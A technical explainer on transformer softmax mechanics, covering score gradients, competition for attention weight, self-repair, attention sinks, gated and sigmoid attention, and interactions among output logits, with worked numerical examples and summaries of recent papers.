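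$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial b_j}=a_j(1-a_j)\qquad\qquad\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial b_j}=-a_ja_k\quad(k\neq j)$$

Position $j$ gains exactly what the others lose, and each of the others loses in proportion to its own weight. Multiplying these changes by the $u$'s and adding them up gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial b_j}=a_j(1-a_j)u_j-\sum_{k\neq j}a_ja_ku_k=a_j\sum_{k\neq j}a_k\,(u_j-u_k)$$

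The last step uses the fact that $1-a_j$ is the sum of the other weights. The effect of position $j$'s score is therefore $a_j$ times the sum, over every other position $k$, of $a_k$ times the difference in usefulness, $u_j-u_k$. This equals $a_j(u_j-y)$, so raising a score helps if the position is more useful than the current average $y$. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (Litman, 2025) derives the same expression for the effect of a score on the training loss.

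In the example with three positions, the effects of the three scores on the logit are about $+0.103$, $-0.207$ and $+0.104$. The first and third scores have nearly the same effect, although the first position has more than seven times the weight of the third. The second position adds nothing to the logit, but its score has the largest effect because raising it takes weight away from the other two positions. The three effects sum to zero because raising every score by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged.

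The effect of a score can also change sign. Suppose a head attends to two positions with equal scores, and the first has a value of 1. The table shows the effect of raising the first score by 1, which increases that position's weight from 0.5 to about 0.73.

| Value at the second position | Output before | Output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | +0.23 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.27 | −0.23 |

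If one position holds the value 1, attending more to it raises the output when the other position holds 0 and lowers it when the other holds 2. This is a crossover interaction between one position's score and the other position's value, so no change of scale removes it. The interaction between the two scores is less fundamental, because it disappears when the weights are expressed as the logarithm of their ratio, which equals the difference between the scores.

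The same reasoning applies to components in earlier layers, which affect attention by adding to the scores. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) measures how much each component contributes to one attention weight. It takes what the component adds to that position's score, subtracts the attention-weighted average of what it adds to all scores, and multiplies the difference by the position's weight. It then averages this product as all scores go from zero to their actual values. A component that adds 2 to every score has a measured contribution of zero. If it adds 2 only to the score in question, its measured contribution is largest when the position's weight stays near one half as the scores change, and very small when the weight stays close to 0 or 1.

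### Which positions share the weight

The attention weights sum to one within a single head at a single querying position. The positions that compete for this weight are the querying position itself and the earlier positions the head can attend to. Each head in a layer has its own queries and keys, and computes a separate softmax at each querying position. An increase in a position's weight in one head therefore doesn't reduce the weight of any position in another head of that layer.

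Suppose a prompt contains an instruction to answer in French and, further on, a retrieved passage that tells the reader to answer in English. We measure the outcome as the logit of a French word minus the logit of its English equivalent. One head would add 2 to this difference if all its attention weight were on an instruction token, subtract 1 if it were all on a passage token, and add nothing if it were all on other text. The table gives the shares of attention weight when all scores are equal and after an earlier component raises each instruction token's score by 1.39, which multiplies its exponential by four.

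| Part of the prompt | Tokens | Share with equal scores | Share after the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 10 | 10% | 31% |
| Conflicting passage | 40 | 40% | 31% |
| Other text | 50 | 50% | 38% |

The head's contribution to the difference rises from $-0.20$ to about $+0.31$. Most of this, about 0.42, comes from the additional weight on the instruction, and the other 0.09 from the passage losing weight. The unrelated text loses the same proportion of its weight as the passage, so increasing the instruction's weight doesn't selectively reduce the weight on the conflicting text.

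If one head attends to the instruction and another attends to the passage, neither head's softmax affects the other's. Elhage and colleagues showed that heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so the two contributions can oppose each other only as any two terms of a sum can. Two conflicting texts in a prompt therefore don't necessarily compete for attention weight. To find out whether they do, a researcher has to check whether the same head gives weight to both, and whether changing one text's scores changes the other's contribution.

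A tendency learned in training, such as answering in English because most of the training text was English, is stored in the model's learned matrices. It doesn't occupy a position, so no head can give it a share of attention weight. It can affect attention only by shaping the queries, keys and values. For example, an MLP layer may write learned information into the residual stream at a certain position, and a later head may read it by giving that position a share of the weight. The tendency can also bypass attention when an MLP layer adds directly to the logits.

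A trained prefix occupies positions and takes part in the softmax. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) points out that a prefix's influence therefore depends on its length relative to the input. A long prefix can change the attention pattern considerably, but a short one before a long input gets little weight.

As the text after an ordinary instruction grows, the instruction loses weight in the same way. If all tokens have equal scores, a 10-token instruction gets 10% of the weight in a 100-token text and 1% in a 1,000-token text. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) says that one reasoning instruction became less effective in a longer prompt because the instructions competed for attention weight. This is plausible, but the other instructions could just as well have weakened that instruction's effect by adding opposing contributions through other heads.

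*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured how quickly a prompt's influence fades. Xiang gave models two different prompts followed by the same human-written text and compared the residual streams after $t$ tokens of that text. The difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$. In trained models, beyond the first layers, $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7, so doubling the amount of text left 62% to 68% of the difference. If attention were uniform, the prompt's share of the attention weight would eventually halve with each doubling.

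Attention weights alone are a poor guide to the prompt's influence. Tokens after the prompt attend to it and carry some of its content, so a head that attends to them still receives information about the prompt. Xiang calls this the relay path. Some of the weight also goes to attention sinks, which contain nothing specific to the prompt. *HIPO* (2026) tracks the total attention weight on system prompts and user prompts, and warns that such weights are not strict causal proof.

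Xiang's interventions give better evidence because they change the scores directly. Adding a bias to the prompt's scores to cancel the dilution stopped or reversed the fading. A milder bias that grew with the logarithm of the text length made models follow instructions more closely, but they also predicted text slightly less well and repeated the instruction in their answers. In conversations with several turns, a constant bias of the same average size worked about as well. The benefit therefore seems to come from the additional attention to the instruction, which shows that the division of weight can affect what a model does.

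### When positions replace one another

If two positions have the same usefulness, shifting weight between them changes nothing. One consequence is what Edin and colleagues call "attention self-repair". In their example, three positions have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If we ablate only one of the first two scores, softmax gives all the weight to the other of the two, and the output is still 1. If we ablate both, the weight moves to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

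The interaction contrast is $1-1-1+0=-1$, the same as when either of two exposures is enough to make a person ill. It comes entirely from the redistribution of weight. If we instead set one attention weight to zero after the softmax and leave the others unchanged, the output falls to 0.5. Setting both weights to zero lowers it to 0, so the contrast is $1-0.5-0.5+0=0$.

Gradients have the same problem as single ablations. Edin and colleagues prove that if all positions with a weight above some small threshold $\epsilon$ are equally useful, the gradient on each of their scores is at most

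$$\epsilon\,a_j\sum_{k:\,a_k\le\epsilon}|u_j-u_k|$$

The terms for the positions above the threshold are zero because those positions are equally useful, and the remaining positions each have a weight of at most $\epsilon$. Suppose the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, with values of 1, 1 and 0. The gradient on the first score is then about 0.005, although the gradient on the first attention weight is 1. If the second value were 0, the gradient on the first score would be about 0.25, or about 50 times as large.

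*Mean Mode Screaming* (2026), a study of very deep diffusion transformers, proves that if all value vectors in a head are equal, the gradients on the attention scores are exactly zero, so the queries and keys get no training signal. The gradients on the values can remain large.

To look for self-repair in trained models, Edin and colleagues started with the 1% of attention weights that mattered most for the output. They kept the cases where at least two positions had a weight above 0.01 and all such positions were about equally useful. They found self-repair in every input, on average between 65 and 1,200 times, depending on the model and the data set. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a greater effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each one separately.

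These counts show that self-repair is common, but they don't give its share of all attention computations, because a model has many heads and each one computes new weights at every position. The comparison of joint and separate ablations covers only cases that the researchers selected because the positions were similarly useful. It confirms the mechanism in real models, but it can't be used to estimate how often an average attention score interacts with others in this way.

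Edin and colleagues developed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), a method that includes a correction for self-repair. When GIM computes gradients, it recalculates the softmax with a temperature of 2, which makes the weights more equal. In the example above, this increases the third weight from 0.01 to about 0.07, so the difference between the third value and the other two has more effect on the gradient. GIM also holds the normalization divisors fixed and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

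One benchmark tests how well a method finds the connections in a model that are responsible for a task. Its score is based on how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remains when only the highest-ranked connections are kept, averaged over different numbers of connections. GIM scored 2.13 on average, compared with 1.56 for the next-best method with a complete set of results. The score can exceed 1 because removing connections that work against the correct answer can make the preference stronger than in the full model. On a second score, which ignores whether a connection helps or hurts, GIM only matched the best existing method.

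The softmax correction may contribute little to the improvement. In a separate test, Edin and colleagues removed one modification at a time and measured how much the output fell when they replaced the most important tokens in the input. For Llama 3.2 1B on a set of yes-or-no questions, the full method scored 0.69. The score was 0.68 without the softmax correction, 0.36 without the fixed divisors, and 0.45 without the halving. The softmax correction mattered more in some other cases. For Qwen2.5 3B on hate-speech detection, removing it lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.50.

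The correction is appropriate for estimating what happens when several scores change together, as they may when a component in an early layer affects many positions. If a researcher wants to know the effect of changing only one position, the small gradient is the right answer.

Redundancy also makes attention weights harder to interpret. *AttnTrace* (2025) presents a method for finding the texts in a prompt that caused an output. The paper shows that as more of the important tokens have similar internal vectors, the largest weight any of them can receive falls. If four positions have identical keys, for example, each can receive at most a quarter of the weight. The method therefore examines random subsets of the texts, so that fewer duplicates share the weight.

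Two redundant positions compete for weight, because each would get more if the other were absent. But neither reduces what the head adds to the residual stream, and the output is the same whichever has more weight. If the outcome being considered is the output, it is clearer to call the positions redundant than competing. Edin and colleagues compare them to two soldiers in a firing squad who each fire a fatal shot. Stopping only one soldier from firing doesn't change the result, but this doesn't mean the soldiers are working against each other.

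### Why training tends to produce one winner

In a trained model, a head often gives most of its weight to one or a few positions. The task may require this, but training itself may also favor it. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which training raises the score of a position whose value reduces the loss more than average. The added weight gives that value a larger share of the next update, which makes it still more useful to the queries that attend to it.

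In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) prove how far training can concentrate the softmax weights in a simplified model. The model has one set of scores and one value vector per position, and training changes both freely. Its output is the weighted average of the values, and the task is to align this average with a fixed target direction. Equal weights would solve the task, since training could move all the values toward the target.

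With the logistic loss, the two-class version of the loss that language models use, the weights instead converge to 1 for one position and 0 for all others. If all weights start out equal, the position whose value initially agrees most with the target ends up with all the weight, even if its lead is tiny. The gaps between the positions' usefulness keep growing during training. The proof guarantees only a slow decline in the other positions' weights, because its upper bound on their ratio to the top position's weight falls roughly with the inverse of the logarithm of training time.

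The outcome depends on the loss and on how the model turns scores into weights. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so training keeps changing the scores. With a squared loss, the model can fit its target exactly, and the weights become only partly concentrated. When Varre and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 without dividing by a total, the effect did not appear. They attribute the difference to the comparison with the average, the $u_j-y$ in the derivative above, which a sigmoid lacks. The effect also requires the scores and values to train together.

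The model is much simpler than a transformer. In a real attention layer, the same matrices produce the scores and values for every text, so training can't adjust each position freely, and different texts require different outputs. But experiments with more realistic models are consistent with the simple model's results. Varre and colleagues compared a softmax-attention language model with a sigmoid-attention one. Both had 7 billion parameters, and other researchers had trained them with the same settings and computing power. Heads in the softmax model gave a considerably larger share of their weight to the highest-scoring token.

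They also trained small transformers to classify sequences in which every token revealed the correct class. Although a head could have used all the tokens equally, changing a single token was often enough to reverse the prediction of a softmax model with one layer and one head. This weakness gradually disappeared with more heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens. Each head divides its own total weight, so a token that gets almost no weight in one head can still get most of the weight in another.

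Concentration over training is a different process from the division of weight within one pass. During training, a lead reinforces itself, much as one species drives out another in the Lotka–Volterra model when both values of $\alpha$ are 1.5. Within a pass, the head computes all the scores before applying softmax once, so a position's weight doesn't affect its own score or any other position's. Training produces a set of matrices, and the position to which they give the most weight can change from one text to the next.

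### In what sense positions compete

Attention weights are all positive, so whether positions push the output in different directions depends on their values. The softmax works the same way whether positions push in opposite directions, as the instruction and the conflicting passage do, or in the same direction, as redundant positions do.

When one position in an attention head gets more weight, the other positions together always get less. This trade-off is stricter than in normalization, where a larger contribution from one component can increase another's. Attention weight resembles a scarce resource, so an ecologist could call this exploitation competition. Whether the loss of weight changes the head's output depends on how much the values differ.

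When one score rises and the others stay the same, all other weights shrink by the same factor, whether those positions hold conflicting, supporting or irrelevant information. An earlier component can change the weight of one position relative to a particular other position by changing the query. In the first example, changing the query from $(2,1)$ to $(1,2)$ swaps the weights of the first two positions and leaves the third at 0.090. This selectivity comes from the query-key scores, which are computed before the softmax. A head can also lower a particular token's logit through the values it adds, as copy-suppression heads do.

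Softmax never excludes a position completely. A score 10 below the highest gives a weight of less than 0.005%, which is usually negligible, but a long text may contain thousands of such positions, and their combined weight can matter. Sparsemax, whose weights also add up to one, can give a position a weight of exactly zero. It subtracts a common threshold from all scores and sets any negative result to zero. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1, so the first position gets all the weight.

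## Attention sinks, gates and attention without a fixed total

The attention weights in a head add up to one even when no position holds anything relevant. The head then adds an average of irrelevant values to the residual stream. In trained models, much of this weight usually goes to an attention sink, a position whose value vector is close to zero. If most of the total goes to a sink, the other positions may compete much less than the fixed total suggests.

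### Where the unused weight goes

The sink is usually the first position. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained a model with 15 billion parameters in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention weight on average, and 83% in one layer. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that 77% of the heads in GPT-2 XL, 92% in LLaMA2 7B and 99% in LLaMA3 8B give the first token more than 30% of their weight on average. The content of the text matters little, since random tokens still produced a sink in 91% of the heads in LLaMA3 8B.

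In LLaMA3 8B, the value vector at the first position is much shorter than the average for other tokens. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set the first token's value to zero and found that performance hardly changed. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines sinks by the mismatch between a position's attention weight and its contribution, so a high weight alone doesn't make a position a sink. Punctuation marks, for example, can attract a lot of weight but also carry information about the text before them.

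A small value at the sink is what lets a head stay nearly silent. Suppose the head's output must have a length of at most $\delta$, the sink's value has a length of at most $c_0$, and every other value extends at least $c_1$ in some common direction. If the sink has weight $a$, the output extends at least $(1-a)c_1-a\,c_0$ in that direction. This can't exceed $\delta$, so

$$a\ \ge\ \frac{c_1-\delta}{c_0+c_1}$$

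With $c_1=1$, $c_0=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, the sink needs at least 86% of the weight. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this form. If the other values have no common direction, they can cancel, and the head may not need a sink.

The sink must also score highly with almost every query. Gu and colleagues found that the first key in LLaMA3 8B has a small norm but points in nearly the same direction as the queries. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that part of each GPT-2 query is a learned constant, and that removing it greatly weakens the sink. Sun and colleagues found stronger sinks in models whose heads use query and key vectors with more dimensions, which leave more room to separate the sink's key from the others.

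Gu and colleagues also tested whether the sink has to be a token. They gave each head in a model with about 60 million parameters an extra learned key, with its value fixed at zero. The sink moved to this key in 73% of the heads and disappeared from the first token, while the loss stayed about the same (3.72 instead of 3.73). When they replaced the zero with a fixed vector of large norm, only 1.5% of the heads had a sink at the extra key, and 26% had one at the first token. So the unused attention weight went to the extra key only when the key's value added little to the output.

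### A task that softmax can't do without a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that sinks are necessary for one kind of task, and not just a by-product of training. The task is modeled on heads that are active only in certain contexts, such as a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

Each input consists of a start token, several tokens with random content, and one trigger token that also has random content. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of all tokens so far except the start token. It has to output zero everywhere else.

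By the theorem, any single-layer softmax model with a small enough worst-case error must give the start token nearly all the attention weight at every position except the trigger. More exactly, for any weight and any probability below 1, there is an error level below which the model must give the start token at least that weight at all these positions with at least that probability.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an accurate model gives ordinary tokens a noticeable weight where the output should be zero. Its value matrix must then map those tokens almost to zero. But the output at the trigger has to depend on the same tokens. With their values almost zero, the model would give nearly the same answer there for some inputs with clearly different averages, so it can't be accurate.

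For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer must have a sink at some position. This matches the experiments, which used inputs of 16 tokens. A one-layer softmax model gave the start token almost all the weight at every position before and after the trigger. In a four-layer model with four heads per layer, some heads had strong sinks and at least one had none.

Ran-Milo also constructs a model with ReLU attention that solves the task exactly without a sink. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and divides by the number of positions instead of the total of the scores, so all weights can be zero at once. When Ran-Milo trained such models, they solved the task about as well as the softmax models, and the weight on the start token stayed near zero.

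The proof doesn't depend on the exponential in softmax. It applies whenever the weights add up to at least some positive constant and an additional position can't increase the existing weights. Gu and colleagues' results agree with this. In their small models, 18% of heads had a sink with softmax, compared with 0.4% with sigmoid attention, which doesn't divide the weights by their total. Adding that division to sigmoid attention raised the figure to 30%.

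The theorem doesn't show that every sink in a language model exists for this reason. A fixed total also isn't enough to produce a sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports that changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink from models with about a million parameters.

### A learned sink is a gate

Some recent models have a separate sink that isn't a token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned number in each head that enters the denominator of the softmax. If position $j$ has score $b_j$ and the learned number is $s$, the weights are

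$$a_j=\frac{e^{b_j}}{e^{s}+\sum_k e^{b_k}}$$

The weights on the tokens now add up to less than one, and the rest belongs to the sink, which has no value vector. To see what this does, write $Z$ for the sum of $e^{b_k}$ over all tokens, and multiply and divide by $Z$:

$$a_j=\frac{e^{b_j}}{Z}\cdot\frac{Z}{Z+e^{s}}=\text{softmax}(b)_j\cdot\text{sigmoid}(\log Z-s)$$

The first factor is the ordinary softmax weight. The second is a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for every position, so it acts as a gate on the head's whole output. Fu and colleagues derive the same result and point out that an ordinary first-token sink works this way too if its value vector is zero. The gate then equals one minus the weight on the first token.

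For scores of 2, 1 and 0 and $s = 3$, the gate is 0.36, and the weights fall from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. The first weight is still 2.7 times the second.

*Heads of Security* (2026) notes that with a learned sink, adding the same amount to every token's score moves weight between the sink and the tokens. Adding 1 to all three scores in the example raises the gate from 0.36 to 0.60. An earlier component that raises every score equally can therefore make a GPT-OSS head contribute much more.

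Gated attention leaves the softmax unchanged and computes a separate gate from the residual stream at the querying position. Qiu, Wang and colleagues compared several such gates in their 15-billion-parameter model. The table gives perplexity (the exponential of the loss), where lower is better.

| Gate | Weight on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One number for each entry of a head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
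| One number for each head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The last gate can weaken a head but not switch it off, and it leaves the sink almost unchanged. The sink mostly disappears only when each head has its own gate that depends on the input and can get close to zero. This is good evidence that the large weight on the first token serves to switch heads off.

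Gates can also improve the model without removing the sink. The gate that stays above 0.5 leaves the sink in place, yet it provides nearly half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute this improvement to nonlinearity, because without a gate the value and output matrices act as a single linear map.

Gates also made training more stable. In one comparison of models with 1.7 billion parameters, the ungated model diverged at a high learning rate, while the gated one trained normally and performed better than it had at a lower rate. On long texts, gates helped mainly beyond the length used in training. At 32,000 tokens, the ungated model scored 79.5 on a retrieval benchmark and the gated one 79.8. After the researchers extended the context to 128,000 tokens without further training, the scores were 31.7 and 58.8.

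Fu and colleagues compared ordinary attention, a learned sink and a gate in models with 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters. At 2 billion parameters, the average benchmark scores were 45.5, 46.4 and 46.3 respectively. They rank gated attention first, but it came first at all three sizes only with an additional training loss that spreads activity more evenly among heads. Without that loss, the learned sink did slightly better than the gate at the two larger sizes.

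Both designs are now in use. Fu and colleagues list GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V4 as models with learned sinks, and Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as models with gates. Kimi K3 uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers and linear attention, which has no softmax, in the other 69.

A learned sink may not completely replace the first token, which can still receive substantial attention weight in DeepSeek-V4. The evidence on GPT-OSS conflicts. Qiu, Huang and colleagues report that its learned sinks effectively stop real tokens from acting as sinks, but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds first-token sinks in the middle layers of the 20-billion-parameter version. Qiu, Huang and colleagues averaged attention maps over all layers, which could hide a sink that exists only in some. The second paper suggests that a learned sink without a value vector can't add a constant vector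 to the output, so the model may still use the first token for this.

### Attention without a shared total

Sigmoid attention goes further than a gate because one position's score has no effect on another's weight. If a text contains $n$ positions, the weight is

$$a_j=\text{sigmoid}(b_j-\log n)$$

*Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues, 2024) uses the term $-\log n$ because training is unstable when the outputs are too large at the start. Without it, 4,096 positions with scores of zero would each have a weight of 0.5, for a total of 2,048. The term reduces that total to just under one, and the total can then rise or fall as training changes the scores.

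They trained language models with both kinds of attention. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Parameters | Context | Extra normalization | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2,048 | No | 49.4 | 49.5 |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | No | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | Yes | 49.4 | 50.2 |
| 7 billion | 4,096 | Yes | 59.0 | 59.6 |

Sigmoid attention matched softmax at the shorter context. At the longer one, slight instabilities made it perform worse than softmax until Ramapuram and colleagues normalized the output of each attention layer before adding it to the residual stream. Gu and colleagues, who didn't use this step, found a slightly higher loss with sigmoid attention than with softmax at 1 billion parameters (3.10 compared with 3.07). Ramapuram and colleagues also tried ReLU attention, which did as well as the alternatives in image classification when suitably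 normalized, but was unstable and performed worse in speech recognition.

The extra normalization makes positions depend on one another again, because their contributions share a divisor. In the 7-billion-parameter model, positions therefore no longer compete for a fixed total of weight, but their contributions still interact before reaching the residual stream.

Linear attention also has no fixed total. It updates a fixed-size state at each token and reads from that state instead of comparing the query with every earlier key. In a comparison by Qiu, Huang and colleagues at 2 billion parameters, a model with linear attention had a lower loss (1.933) than the softmax models with and without a gate. The state has limited capacity, and current versions of linear attention, including the one in Kimi K3, let old content fade and overwrite parts of it with new content. A later token can therefore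 erase what an earlier one stored, which is closer to direct interference than anything softmax does.

| Design | Total weight on tokens | Does raising one score lower other weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, with or without a first-token sink | One | Yes |
| Softmax with a learned sink | Less than one | Yes |
| Softmax with a gate on the output | One, before the gate | Yes |
| Sigmoid or ReLU attention | Not fixed | No |

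### Whether a sink makes the total slack

If a sink holds 90% of the weight, a position with relevant content can gain a little weight, mostly from the sink, while the other positions' weights barely change. Suppose an instruction token and a passage token each have 5%, and an earlier component doubles the exponential of the instruction token's score. After normalization, the instruction token has about 9.5% of the weight, the sink 85.7% and the passage token 4.8%.

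| | Before | After doubling | After multiplying by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 90% | 85.7% | 15.1% |
| Instruction token | 5% | 9.5% | 84.0% |
| Passage token | 5% | 4.8% | 0.8% |

With the sink, doubling the instruction token's exponential reduces the passage token's weight by only a twentieth. Without a sink, the two tokens would have started at 50% each, and the passage token would have lost a third of its weight. But when the instruction token's exponential grows a hundredfold, the passage token loses 83% of its weight even with the sink. The fixed total therefore causes little competition between the two tokens while the head is mostly idle, but much more once the head becomes active, which is when its output matters most.

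In general, if position $j$ has weight $a_j$ and its score rises by $\Delta$, every other weight is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1+a_j(e^{\Delta}-1)}$$

The sink's weight doesn't appear in this formula. A sink protects the other positions only by keeping $a_j$ small, which evenly spread attention over a long text would also do.

A sink also creates an interaction. Suppose a component changes the query so that the first key matches it less well, and the sink's weight falls from 90% to 80%. The instruction token and the passage token both rise from 5% to 10%. Both contributions to the logit double, whatever their signs, and neither token gains at the other's expense. If the head would add $+3$ to the logit with all its weight on the instruction token and $-1$ with all of it on the passage token, its contribution rises from $+0.10$ to $+0.20$. The component has changed how much both tokens affect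 the logit without adding any information about either text. Qiu, Huang and colleagues describe sinks as rescaling factors rather than contributors.

Tokens with real content can still crowd one another out. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to find the relevant document among many in its prompt. The model found the right one for 95.8% of queries when there were 500 documents, but for only 0.2% when there were 10,000, or about a million tokens. In one layer, the relevant document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew, although the size of the output barely changed.

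Adding a sink that took the length into account barely helped. The gate equation predicts this, because a sink shrinks the weights of relevant and irrelevant documents by the same factor. Multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents helped, because it increases the ratios between weights. This scaling and a method that limits attention to fewer documents together raised the success rate to 20.0%.

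Removing the fixed total might not have solved this problem either. With sigmoid attention, the relevant document would keep its weight, but thousands of small irrelevant contributions would still add up, and the next normalization step would divide the whole sum by a larger number.

### Whether positions have to compete

The results for sigmoid and linear attention suggest that competition between positions for a fixed total of attention weight is optional. Models with up to 7 billion parameters can learn language about as well without it, and Ran-Milo's task is easier without it.

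Some control over the size of a head's output seems harder to give up. Sigmoid attention needed a correction for the length of the text and, at longer contexts, an extra normalization step. Qiu, Huang and colleagues attribute its instability to the lack of the rescaling that softmax and a sink provide together. Gates can also control output size, without requiring positions to compete.

The developers of GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V4 and the recent Qwen models kept softmax and added a sink or a gate, so positions in these models still compete for weight. The developers may have kept softmax partly because existing software and training methods suit it, so their choice doesn't show that it is better. Most layers in Kimi K3 have no softmax.

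Changing the design of a model after training has different effects, because the model's other weights have adapted to that design. When Gu and colleagues trained models with an extra sink and then removed it, the first token didn't become the sink again, and performance dropped significantly.

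## What the output softmax does to summed logits

The output softmax runs once per prediction, after the last layer. It divides probability among tokens, whereas the attention softmax divides weight among positions. If the final normalization divisor is held fixed, each logit is a sum of component contributions. *ACE* (2025), a paper on editing a model's stored facts, states this as a theorem about MLP neurons, with interaction terms equal to zero. The derivation omits the final normalization and treats each neuron's activation as given. Under those assumptions, any interaction between components in the probabilities must arise in the softmax.

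### With two tokens, the interaction is removable

Suppose two possible next tokens start with equal logits, and two components each raise the first token's logit by 2 relative to the second's. The first token's probability is 0.50 with neither component, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both. The interaction contrast is $0.98-0.88-0.88+0.50$, or about $-0.28$.

With two tokens, the softmax reduces to

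$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)}}\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p}=z_1-z_2$$

The quantity on the right is the log-odds of the first token. It is 0 with neither component, 2 with one and 4 with both, so the contrast is zero. Log-odds rise whenever the probability rises, so the interaction is removable. The same transformation works for every component and prompt, not just for one set of four measurements.

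On the probability scale, even the sign of the interaction depends on where the token starts.

| First token's lead at the start | Neither | One | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.28 |

Gotthardt and Steglich (2026), in *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*, deal with the same problem in models of friendship networks. In these models, people take turns to create a tie, drop one or do nothing, and a softmax gives the probability of each option. If an option has probability $p$ and its score rises by $\Delta$, its probability rises by

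$$\frac{p(1-p)(e^{\Delta}-1)}{1+p(e^{\Delta}-1)}$$

Adding 2 to the score raises a probability of 0.50 by 0.38, but a probability of 0.88 by only 0.10. Gotthardt and Steglich call an interaction mechanical if it comes only from the curve that converts scores to probabilities, and conceptual if the scores themselves contain an interaction. In data on friendships among Glasgow pupils, they found that reciprocity and shared friends reinforced each other when pupils formed ties, but partly substituted for each other when pupils kept them. The curve alone could produce some of this pattern, since any particular new tie is unlikely and existing ties usually last.

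Mechanical interactions still affect what the model generates, because sampling uses probabilities. In 1,000 samples, the first component would add about 380 occurrences of the token and the second about 100. The training loss uses the logarithm of the probability, so the first component lowers the loss by 0.57 and the second by 0.11.

For very unlikely tokens, by contrast, the two components together raise the probability by more than the sum of their separate effects. Berrington de González and Cox note that when a probability is small, effects that add on the log-odds scale nearly multiply on the probability scale. A token with a probability of 0.1% would rise to 0.7% with one component and to 5.2% with both. Testing each component separately for its effect on a rare, harmful output could therefore lead someone to badly underestimate their combined effect.

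Ding defines interaction for logistic models in two ways, one for odds and one for probabilities. Probability is the right scale for predicting how often a model will produce a token. Log-odds are better for describing what the components do, because their contributions add up before the softmax. Interaction measured in probability depends mostly on where the sum falls on the logistic curve.

### With three tokens, an effect can change direction

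Suppose there are three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Component X adds 1 to the logit of $a$, 2 to the logit of $b$ and nothing to the logit of $c$. Component Y adds 4 to the logit of $b$ only.

| Components | Logits | Probability of $a$ | Probability of $b$ | Probability of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $(0,-2,0)$ | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.468 |
| X only | $(1,0,0)$ | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| Y only | $(0,2,0)$ | 0.107 | 0.787 | 0.107 |
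| Both | $(1,4,0)$ | 0.047 | 0.936 | 0.017 |

X raises the probability of $a$ from 0.468 to 0.576 without Y, when token $b$ is unlikely, but lowers it from 0.107 to 0.047 with Y, when $b$ is likely. This is a crossover interaction, so no increasing transformation of the probability of $a$ can remove it.

The effects of X and Y don't simply add in the log-odds of $a$ against all other tokens together, because these log-odds equal $z_a-\log(e^{z_b}+e^{z_c})$ and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials isn't additive. Pairwise log-odds are additive, so X adds 1 to the log-odds of $a$ against $c$ and subtracts 1 from those of $a$ against $b$ whether or not Y is present.

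X raises the probability of $a$ only if $c$ is at first more than $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely as $b$. In general, if a component adds $\delta_t$ to each token's logit, the probability of $a$ rises when

$$e^{\delta_a}>\sum_t p_t\,e^{\delta_t}$$

where $p_t$ are the probabilities before the change. A boost to a token's logit therefore helps the token only if it is larger than a kind of average boost, in which likely tokens count for more.

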